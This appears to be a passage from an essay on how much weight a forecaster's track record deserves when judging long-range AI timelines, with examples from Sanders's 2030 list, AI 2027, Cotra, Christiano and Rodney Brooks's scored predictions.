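
Those figures give a success rate of 48%, which is hard to interpret because it would be excellent for events the forecasters thought 20% likely and terrible for events they thought 90% likely. Even with 69 independent results, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points.

An outside grader removes one source of bias, but someone still has to decide what counts as a correct forecast. *Situational Awareness*, an essay from 2024, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that open models would fade, as clearly wrong. The grader stated in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes the standard harder to adjust later. But "on track" is itself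 a forecast, so only the "clearly wrong" verdict, out of eight, is close to final.

### Sanders's list for 2030

Besides the 0.4% forecast for 2043, Sanders made some predictions that people can check much sooner. In an online discussion of the paper, Sanders listed things he expected not to exist by 2030. They include AI that can:

- drive in any country;
- get into a 2017 Toyota Prius and drive it;
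- teach people to swim;
- clean his home, including the laundry;
- do all of the job he had at OpenAI in 2023.

None of these seems to exist as of December 2026, though nobody has formally graded the list. Sanders is probably most likely to be wrong about the last one, because he was a research engineer and AI has improved fastest at that kind of work. If Lifland and his colleagues are right about 2027, Sanders will lose that one years before the deadline.

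The list also includes AI managers, for which the lack of resolution criteria already matters. Based on the struggling café and shop that Wiblin described, a strict grader would say that useful AI managers don't exist yet, while a lenient one would say that Sanders has already been wrong.

He gave no probabilities, so even a complete set of results couldn't show whether he was calibrated. A perfect score would also add little support for the 0.4% estimate, because many people who expect transformative AI in the late 2030s would also doubt that a robot will be driving a 2017 Prius in 2030. A wrong forecast would be more informative, particularly on home cleaning, since his paper treated good, cheap robots as a separate obstacle. If AI could do his old job but none of the physical tasks, he would have been wrong about AI research but might still be right about the economy.

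### Does short-range skill carry over?

The best reason to judge a long-range forecast by the forecaster's record is that forecasters often use the same picture of AI to predict both next year and 2040. If their predictions about next year keep turning out wrong, the forecast for 2040 needs revising. This test works only if the forecaster makes predictions along the way. Redwood Research gave Anthropic some credit for publicly predicting powerful AI by early 2027, but criticised it for not also predicting what should happen before then.

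*AI 2027* adjusts its later dates by measuring how fast events are moving compared with its scenario, then stretching or shortening the rest to match. This assumes that the first two years and the later ones will be off by a similar factor. That is doubtful, because the early part mostly extends existing trends, while the later part depends on what happens after AI takes over research, which nobody has seen. Kokotajlo himself gave this method little weight in his August forecast.

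Cotra's 2020 forecast, which had a median of 2050, shows that a long-range forecast can be unreliable even when some of its inputs prove accurate. According to Scott Alexander's review, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she came close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to factors of 3.7 and 243. Anyone who had checked only the first two inputs would reasonably have trusted the 2050 median and been misled.

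Milestones were arriving early in Cotra's 2026 results, but she didn't think she should automatically raise her probabilities for much more extreme events, such as AI taking over AI research entirely. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and AI tends to be better at such tasks. The 2022 tournament somewhat supports her caution, since participants' near-term accuracy had almost no relationship with their views on risk by 2100.

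The same problem arises between fields. In *Self driving car bets* (2023), Christiano wrote that slow progress on self-driving cars had made him expect AI to take longer, but that he still put the chance of "truly crazy stuff" within ten years at 30% or more. One reason he gave was that people working on self-driving cars had thought his forecast for the cars too optimistic, whereas the AI researchers he most respected thought 30% was too low. This difference gives his AI forecast some support, but less than it seems to, because he may respect those researchers partly for seeing AI as he does.

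A record can also encourage someone to expect more of the same just before things change. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions in 2018 and has scored them every year without editing the originals, which is better practice than most forecasters follow. Five years later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, Brooks (2023) concluded that progress in his three fields would be even slower overall than he had first thought. Language models then improved extremely quickly, though household robots did not.

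Zvi argues that past failures of prediction matter much less than what happens next. That is good advice for people who can assess the evidence themselves, since a strong argument doesn't get weaker because its author was wrong about last year. Most readers can't assess the evidence on AI, so they have to decide whom to trust.

One critic of public bets argues that, for long-range forecasts, a willingness to bet is no substitute for a record of calibrated predictions. The critic would rather know whether a person's forecasts are public and specific, whether they cover intermediate steps, and how many have already come true. This view is statistically sound, because an open bet provides no results and a settled one provides only a single result, on a question the bettor helped to choose. However, a bet involves an opponent who has a reason to check the wording, which most of the self-graded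 lists of predictions lack.
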